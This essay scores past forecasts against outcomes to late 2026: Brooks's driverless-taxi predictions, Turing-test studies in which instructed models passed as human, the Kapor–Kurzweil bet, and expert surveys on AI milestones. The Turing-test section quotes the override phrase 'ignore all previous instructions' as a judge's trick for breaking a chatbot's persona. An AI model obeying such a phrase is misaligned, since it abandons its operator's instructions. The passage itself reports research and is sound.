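### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions with dates about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give the date as "no earlier than" a certain year. The table shows his main predictions about driverless taxis, judged by their original wording.

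| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Arguable |
| The same in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, with cars used only as taxis | True |
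| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | At least 16 | Not yet due |
| A service in a major city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area | 2032 | Waymo has offered something very close in San Francisco since 2024 | False, or nearly so |
| Service on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | No service | Not yet due |

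Brooks does not accept the fourth verdict. He agrees that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he described and that it arrived eight years before his date. But in January 2025 he created a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what the industry had promised. In the summer of 2026 he wrote that he wanted to count his predictions in this category as accurate.

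Brooks mainly argues that in 2018 everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no human help. Waymo's cars need help from remote staff and from people on the street. Through an app called Honk, Waymo pays people around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. Brooks thinks this matters beyond the definition, because the point of removing the driver was to make taxis cheap. If the company has to pay other people to do parts of the driver's job, the service may never make enough money to spread. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business succeeds.

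A commenter in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the website Hacker News, called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo drove about 10,000 miles in California for each disengagement. That figure isn't a good answer to Brooks, because advice from a remote employee doesn't count as a disengagement. A disengagement is a moment in testing when the automated system gives up control or a person takes over.

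A stronger argument against Brooks is that his prediction says "driverless", and a Waymo taxi has no driver. Under the SAE standard since 2021, a system can receive remote advice and still qualify as Level 4, as long as it does the driving. Similarly, a human taxi driver who radios the office for directions is still the one driving. Brooks has also relaxed his own rule for the prediction about 50 cities, where he now accepts services with remote staff because he is confident of being right anyway. Under that relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction failed in 2024.

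His one stronger defence relies on the word "arbitrary". Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, whereas an ordinary taxi would. The service therefore falls slightly short of the one he predicted, but it is hard to believe that closing the gap will take until 2032.

Brooks's record also looks better because of how he framed his predictions. Of the 19 dates in his table on cars, only one is a deadline for something to happen: he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He now says that this prediction is in grave danger. The other 18 can fail only if a technology comes early. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an excellent score so far. Brooks did much better than that, because he named specific years at a time when most of the industry was far more hopeful. He keeps a list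 of 20 predictions about driverless cars that were circulating among executives in 2017. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none of those came true. He was right to doubt the industry, but his doubts sometimes went too far. In January 2024 he wrote that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner, but it has not come.

### Fifty cities by 2028

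In the summer of 2026, about 18 months early, Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and reasoned that it could not then expand fivefold in a single year. Within weeks, Waymo had reached 14. Tesla's service in Fort Worth and Zoox's in Las Vegas bring the total to 16. Large suburbs such as Mesa, Arizona, may also count because they are themselves among the 100 biggest cities.

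Brooks will be wrong only if the companies open in about 34 more cities by the end of 2027. That would be remarkable, so he will probably be proved right, but he would have done better to wait. Waymo nearly tripled its number of cities in the first nine months of 2026, and another tripling would bring the total close to 50.

The speed of this expansion seems to have surprised forecasters as well. In November 2025, 12 forecasters on Metaculus expected 5% of Americans to have access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving by October 2028, 10% by December 2030 and 20% by May 2034. Waymo's 14 cities have about 17 million residents, or 5% of the population, so the 5% milestone may have arrived about two years early. This comparison is rough because the service leaves out parts of some cities and includes suburbs of others.

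## 2014 to 2026: machines that pass Turing tests

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges had five-minute typed conversations, and ten of them took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. Its programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The judges were right about Goostman 67% of the time, below the 70% in Turing's 1950 forecast, and the university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test.

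Goostman would have missed the threshold if it had fooled two fewer judges. A program that fools only a quarter of people would still fool at least ten out of thirty judges in about one such test in five.

The character also helped, because judges could put strange replies down to the boy's age or his English, much as judges in 1991 had taken nonsense for whimsy. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues make this criticism in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) and add that Turing never meant 70% as a pass mark. He asked whether interrogators would be wrong about a machine as often as they are in a party game where a man pretends to be a woman. That undermines the university's announcement, but the result is still evidence about whether Turing's forecast came true.

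Kurzweil, who had $10,000 at stake, did not claim victory. He chatted with Goostman and wrote that it lost track of the conversation, repeated itself word for word and often replied with non sequiturs. The event also did not meet the rules of his bet with Kapor, which require two-hour conversations.

Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of writing, soon made chatbots like Goostman obsolete. In 2023 about 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. They recognised the chatbots only 60% of the time. That rate would easily have met Turing's threshold if the chats had lasted five minutes.

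### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran more careful tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge chatted with one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4 as human 54% of the time, the 1960s program ELIZA 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o, which passed for human 77% of the time.

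In this two-party format, a judge who can't tell the difference but tends to trust people will call every partner human, so any machine will seem to pass. In Turing's original game, the interrogator knows that one of the two partners is a machine and has to decide which. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this harder format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026.

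The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to tell apart from a machine. The judge exchanged messages with both on a split screen for up to five minutes and then picked the one who seemed human. The median round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

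GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied useful facts, such as recent news. The other version added a persona: a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o, with basic instructions, and ELIZA served as baselines. Across 1,023 games, judges chose the machine as the human this often:

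| Machine | Instructions | Students as judges | Prolific participants as judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges would take the machine for the human half the time if they could not tell the two apart, or if they weren't paying attention. The researchers included ELIZA to check for inattention. Judges usually spotted ELIZA, so they could tell some machines from people. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, they correctly identified the human much less than half the time.

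A machine can seem more human than a person because judges compare both partners with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. People differ in how well they match the judges' idea of a human, so a machine only has to match it better than most people do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

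Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona doubled its success rate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. This defence of the result is reasonable because neither Turing's forecast nor the Kapor–Kurzweil bet requires the machine to invent its own character.

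Five minutes is very little time to question two strangers, so for the published version the researchers ran another 396 games, each 15 minutes long, with 205 Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

LLaMa played under both time limits, which allows a rough comparison. Among Prolific participants, its success rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games. With about 150 games in each group, a drop of that size could easily be chance. Within the five-minute games, judges also did better against LLaMa when the conversation ran longer, but within the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference. The evidence suggests that longer conversations help judges somewhat, but nobody has tested these models in conversations close to two hours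 long.

### What the judges asked

Most judges made conversation, asking about everyday matters such as the partner's job or plans for the day in 61% of the five-minute games and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined interrogators setting arithmetic and chess problems.

Questions about human experience were among the least effective in these games, though Kapor had expected them to expose a machine that learned from books. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and the models learned from that writing. The result is strong evidence against Kapor's reasoning in the bet, at least for short conversations.

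Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a chatbot abandon its role. Few tried either. These methods may work, or the judges who thought of them may have been better judges anyway. In 1991, Joseph Weintraub had recommended typing gibberish to catch his own winning program.

Most of the reasons judges gave were about style, such as typos, tone and how smoothly the conversation went. Some could say only that one partner felt right. Ignorance was one of the most reliable signs of a human, because a model has to leave out facts that most people don't know if it is to seem human. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because its crude replies seemed too sarcastic or rude for an AI, unlike those of the polite chatbots they were used to.

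The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, and they could test whether a supposed fellow student knew the campus. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real student more than two thirds of the time.

### Tests that machines failed

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 description of the test as closely as they could. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, the human contestant sat in another, and there was no time limit. After deciding, the judge put a sticky note marked "HUMAN" on one laptop and one marked "COMPUTER" on the other. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

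The researchers also ran 37 rounds of Turing's party game, in which a man imitates a woman. Judges were right in only 16 (43%), no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed badly by Turing's own standard, since it fooled one judge while the men fooled 21.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines did well in other experiments. Their own judges took 14 minutes on average, and very few finished within five. But in their data the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and GPT-5 still did well in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The model and its instructions seem to explain the different results better. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, and told it to reply in one or two formal sentences. Jones and Bergen's judges identified GPT-4o as a machine about four times in five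 when it had no persona. The Canterbury result shows that an older model with unhelpful instructions fails, and nobody has published the same experiment with a recent model and a good persona.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a much larger study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, had mixed results. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most tests, judges saw finished output, such as a picture caption, a word association or a record of eye movements, instead of talking with a machine, and said whether a human or an AI had produced it. When they read conversations, they correctly identified 66% of the human contributions but only 47% of the machine ones. Many of the 37 AI systems tested were old by 2026.

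Judges make more mistakes when they read a conversation than when they take part in one. In a live version with one judge, one person and GPT-3.5, the judges identified the machine every time. Some of its replies identified it as an AI that could not discuss politics. The researchers then switched to a LLaMa model with its safeguards disabled, and judges began to make mistakes. Their accuracy improved with more exchanges, which again suggests that a two-hour test would be harder for a machine.

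Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs to act as judges. These beat untrained people at recognising machine-written captions and word associations, and did slightly better on conversations, even though they saw only one sentence at a time. Blenderbot, the chatbot that people found hardest to detect, was the easiest for the programs. Ordinary chatbots make far worse judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. A specially trained detector might be Kapor's best hope of exposing a machine, but the bet's rules seem to have people decide without a computer's help.

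### Objections to the test

The oldest objection to the test is that imitating a person doesn't require intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would pass any Turing test just by looking up its replies. Turing thought that if people could not tell a machine from a human in conversation, they had no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

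The experiments support the critics on one point. GPT-4.5 had more knowledge than the people it competed against, but this didn't help it. Bergen thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and he now regards the test as a measure of humanlikeness. Zhang and colleagues found that how well an AI imitated people had very little to do with its scores on standard measures of performance. One captioning system described pictures more accurately than another but was easier to recognise as a machine.

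Some researchers want to stop judging AI by comparison with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes their article in *Science*, which criticises asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human. They accept that researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but think its underlying idea still shapes discussion of advanced AI. These are good arguments against treating a pass as proof of general intelligence, but they don't affect the forecasts of 1950 and 2002, which were about whether a machine would pass.

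Another complaint is that the judges were amateurs, although Turing said in 1952 that the interrogators should not be experts on machines. Jones and Bergen also found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machines, but this finding only compares ordinary people with one another. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine-written answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Practice with feedback improved ordinary judges' scores only slightly. An expert who had spent weeks looking for a particular model's weaknesses would probably do much better than any of them, and the committee for the 2029 bet is free to appoint one.

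The test can also be unfair to machines, because a person only has to be honest, while a model has to pretend to be human and hide most of its knowledge. Multiplying two large numbers instantly would give it away. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks ability, and passing is better evidence, but mainly of skill at deception. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said. He thinks people should be less confident that the strangers they meet online are human.

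Temtsin and colleagues object to the characters the models play. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was told to be "pretty bad at math", which excuses mistakes just as Goostman's age did. Jones and Bergen answer that an excuse is not enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is there at the same time. This is mostly convincing, since GPT-4.5 had to beat a rival while Goostman needed only to be believable. But the rivals were not very determined. They were students earning course credit or people doing a paid online task, and no one offered them a bonus for convincing the judge.

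### Turing's forecasts

Turing's 1950 forecast came true between 14 and 25 years late, depending on which test counts. He expected machines to reach the 70% threshold by about 2000. If the Goostman event counts, they reached it in 2014. GPT-4 met the threshold in 2024 in a two-party test, where judges identified it correctly only 46% of the time. Requiring a controlled experiment with the three-party game moves the date to 2025.

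By 2025 the threshold had become easy to meet. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each fooled judges more than 30% of the time without a persona. Even ELIZA, which uses rules from the 1960s, fooled 27% of the Prolific participants. This shows how modest Turing's target was. It also makes the Goostman result less impressive, because careless or mistaken judges could get a program most of the way to 30%.

In 1952 Turing forecast that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to stand any chance with no questions barred. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask whatever they liked, and the machines stood a very good chance. On a literal reading, the forecast failed after 73 years. It could still prove right only if "no questions barred" also means unlimited time or a determined opponent, as in the Canterbury experiment. Nobody has shown whether a recent model would pass such a test, so on that reading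 the forecast is still open, though it would be surprising if it held until 2052.

### The 2029 bet

None of these experiments settles the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, which depends on a test held under their own rules. The forecasting question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also states that no other Turing test will play a role. The experiments can still help estimate how a machine would do in the bet's test.

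The computer first has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Suppose that it fools each judge independently with probability *q*. The chance of fooling exactly two is 3*q*²(1 − *q*), and the chance of fooling all three is *q*³. Adding them gives

3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If *q* is 0.5, the computer has a 50% chance of meeting this condition. If *q* is 0.73, the chance is 82%, and at ELIZA's rate of 0.23, it is 13%. Having three judges therefore raises the chance for a machine that fools most people and lowers it for one that fools only a few.

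Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose which of two partners was human, so GPT-4.5 won whenever it seemed more human than its rival, even if neither was convincing. In the bet, each judge gives a separate verdict on each of four candidates, and could call all of them human or reject the machine and two of the people. For the same machine, *q* could therefore be higher or lower than the 0.73 from the GPT-4.5 result.

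The conversations are also 24 times as long, and the judges may be experts. Their verdicts might not be independent. If all three know the same trick, it may work for all of them or for none. In that extreme case, the chance of fooling at least two judges is *q*, or 73%, instead of 82%.

The computer must also meet the ranking condition, which requires its median rank to match or beat those of at least two foils. It is certain to do so if at least two judges place it among their two most human candidates. Its median rank is then 3 or 4, and at most one foil can have a higher median, because a median of 4 requires first place from at least two of the three judges.

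If each judge independently puts the computer in the top two with probability *r*, the chance that at least two do so is 3*r*² − 2*r*³. If judges cannot distinguish the machine from the foils, *r* is 0.5 and the chance is 50%. A few combinations of lower ranks also meet the ranking condition, which raises the chance to the 56% calculated earlier for a perfect imitation. The ranking condition is harder to meet than the first condition, which the same imitation meets 84% of the time if each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

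To pass reliably, a machine has to seem more human than most of the humans. GPT-4.5 did this for five minutes and GPT-5 probably did it for fifteen, though the idea sounded almost absurd in 2002. If a future model could do it for two hours, with *r* at 0.73, it would pass the ranking at least 82% of the time.

Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win the bet. The 85% chance on Metaculus in late October 2025 came from 525 forecasters. At about the same time, the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two markets on whether an AI would pass the bet's test in time, at 52% and 55%. Another Metaculus question (Metaculus, 2022), on when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, had a median forecast of 10 May 2029. That is less than eight months before the bet's deadline, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by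 then. The forecasters who gave Kurzweil 85% either expected his test to be easier than that one or were more optimistic.

Kurzweil is the favourite, but 85% seems slightly too high. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and he still has three years of progress ahead. The known tricks for exposing a machine exploit the kind of fault that developers can fix. But a commercial chatbot will normally say that it is an AI, so somebody has to prepare a model that will claim to be human through six hours of interviews in each trial. Much also depends on the committee, since even a perfect imitation would probably lose if the committee required it to pass all three trials.

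## 2016 to 2026: AI milestones that came earlier than forecast

Computer chess champions, driverless taxis and machines that pass for human in conversation all arrived later than the best-known early forecasts. Many other AI milestones have since arrived earlier than experts expected, including two in mathematics that came more than twenty years early. Three large surveys since 2016 have recorded AI researchers' forecasts for much the same list of tasks.

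### How the expert surveys work

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey in May and June 2016. They invited 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A second survey in 2022 had 738 respondents. The third, in October 2023, drew on six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Only about 15% of the people contacted for it took part, even though the organisers offered them $50.

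Survey respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. The forecast dates are therefore for a first demonstration, or slightly before one.

Each respondent considered four tasks chosen at random and gave three pairs of numbers for each, such as a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the three points, then averaged everyone's curves. The group's median date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance that AI can do a task by 2030 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2030, although two of the three think it will probably happen later.

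In 2016, only 24 to 52 people considered each task, compared with about 250 in 2023. AI researchers also aren't necessarily good forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

### How the question changes the answer

The surveys asked half the respondents when AI would have a given probability of being able to do a task, and the other half how probable this was by a given year. A consistent person would give matching answers, but the two groups differed widely. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the typical respondent in the first group gave an even chance that within 40 years a machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical respondent in the second group gave only a 30% chance by the same date. In 2023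 the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. People asked for a year gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while people asked for a probability gave it 27.5%. For automating truck drivers' work, both groups gave 50% within ten years.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. One possible reason is that respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and shop assistant, before they answered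 about all jobs.

The published dates give equal weight to both ways of asking the question, because nobody knows which is more accurate. A forecast of 20 years might easily have been 14 or 28 if the question had been asked differently, so a milestone that comes a few years early is weak evidence that researchers misjudged it.

### Eight milestones

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey in February 2023, counting only what laboratories had shown publicly. The table combines some of those judgments with later results. All the forecasts except the last come from 2016.

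| Milestone | Median forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 | Over 3 years late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | At least a year late |
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | Met by February 2023 | At least a year early |
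| Write a school history essay that would get high marks | 2026 | In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays | About 3 years early |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic one from a new angle | 2028 | Met by February 2023 | At least 5 years early |
| Beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they have | 2034 | Not met by February 2023 | Not yet due |
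| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2050 | A program solved 8 of the 12 problems during the December 2025 contest | About 24 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no more human input (2023 survey) | 2050 | AI solved two Millennium Prize problems in late 2026 | About 24 years early, if some human guidance is allowed |

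The Go forecast was for when a machine would win with as little practice as a person. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000.

The table looks more one-sided than it should, because milestones predicted for 2050 cannot yet be late. Across all 32 tasks from 2016, researchers were about right on the overall pace up to February 2023. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by then, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9.

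The researchers were much less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if the waits had been shorter by the same factor. But giving every task the same 28% chance, roughly the researchers' average, would have scored 0.22. The scoring was slightly unfair to the researchers because it rounded their probabilities down, but 0.21 is still a poor result for experts.

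Researchers had given eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by then, and four of those were. Of the other four, three involved video games and one was folding laundry. Six more tasks had become feasible although researchers had given them less than a 50% chance: writing Python, transcribing speech, making the video, explaining a game-playing program's moves and answering two kinds of difficult question. All six involve only text, sound or images.

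Researchers' forecasts moved both earlier and later as AI improved. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 survey with later ones, the dates for only 3 of 18 tasks had moved earlier, while 15 had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, but the average change was only one year. The date by which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in the same period.

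### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for a top journal. By 2023 they had cut this estimate to 22 years, but they still expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

The Putnam contest was the first of the table's two mathematical milestones that AI reached. According to the website of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, a program called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the competition. It is debatable whether that matched the very best students, but the exact score hardly matters because the following year's results were so much harder to achieve.

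In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

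The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers established within a day that it was correct. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

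The forecast required the machine to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", which is a stricter condition than correctness. Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, writes that Alpöge produced the proof with help from Anthropic's AI, Claude, so a person was involved throughout. It is harder to tell how much people contributed to OpenAI's solution. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related progress, made with Alpöge, and described his dealings with OpenAI.

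A strict judge could therefore say that the milestone has not quite happened. But the forecast of 2050 would look reasonable only if removing the remaining human guidance took about eight times as long as the period between the 2023 survey and the two proofs. The choice of question cannot explain the error either, because halving the 27-year forecast would still give a date in 2037.

If the proofs count, the ratio of actual to predicted wait is about 0.11, compared with 4 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction. The researchers did allow for surprises. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 27 years would imply a 7% chance within three, and one event that unlikely would not show that the researchers were badly calibrated. But professional forecasters were just as surprised by an easier mathematical milestone.

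### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, usually in fields where they have no special training. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known, and the institute's report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

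One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Three other questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). AI did better on all of them than most participants expected:

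| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but both groups did badly on the Olympiad question. The squared error was 0.95 for the forecast of 2.3% and 0.84 for the forecast of 8.6%. A forecast of 50% would have given 0.25. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, also won a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics a few years after being too optimistic about self-driving cars in 2016.

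On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, forecasters expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

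Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

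Even so, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow changes. Still, a forecaster in 2022 who knew nothing about AI could have learned something useful by extending the trend in past benchmark scores.

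### Jobs, physical work and one-year claims

AI has not outpaced predictions about whole jobs in the same way. The best-known came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage.

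That is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, since hospitals clearly needed them. It is weaker evidence against his technical claim. Even if a program could read scans better than radiologists, demand for them could keep rising because they do other work and the number of scans can grow.

The same website marks three predictions about 2025 from heads of AI companies as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code. All three made these predictions in 2024 or 2025, so they were forecasting over a much shorter period than the researchers surveyed in 2016. Like the carmakers, they had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

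Altman's claim is the hardest to judge, because a few companies using agents for real work might count as agents joining the workforce. By August 2026, five of the predictions on the website had been settled, and only Yudkowsky's about the Olympiad was judged correct. The website is deliberately limited to the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a base rate for predictions in general.

For most physical work, it is too early to say whether the forecasts were right. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. In 2023, they expected that a robot would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by itself in 17 years. They expected a Millennium-type problem to take AI ten years longer than that, but AI has now solved two.

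Forecasters remain cautious about AI's progress in mainly non-physical jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every such occupation. To qualify, a system must be on sale, outperform those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert expected that by 2050 most of the survey's panel would agree that such a system exists, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047.

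Those dates are conditional on it happening before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. The year with an even chance overall is therefore later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line puts the even chance at about 2057.

One of the same survey's forecasts, about a narrower task, was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

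This does not mean the 2050 forecast is equally wrong. A system that excelled at software, law and accounting but was mediocre at one other occupation would not meet the definition, and most of the panel would also have to agree that a system had met it. But the panel answered before AI solved the two Millennium problems, so its next forecasts may well give earlier dates.

### Why digital tasks came early

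One explanation is that computers can check work in mathematics and programming almost immediately. A model can write a program, run it, use the error message to revise it and try again thousands of times in a day. The proof checker Lean gives similar feedback on proofs. A robot has to physically pick up a shirt on each attempt, and a driverless car rarely encounters the situations that would be most useful for training it.

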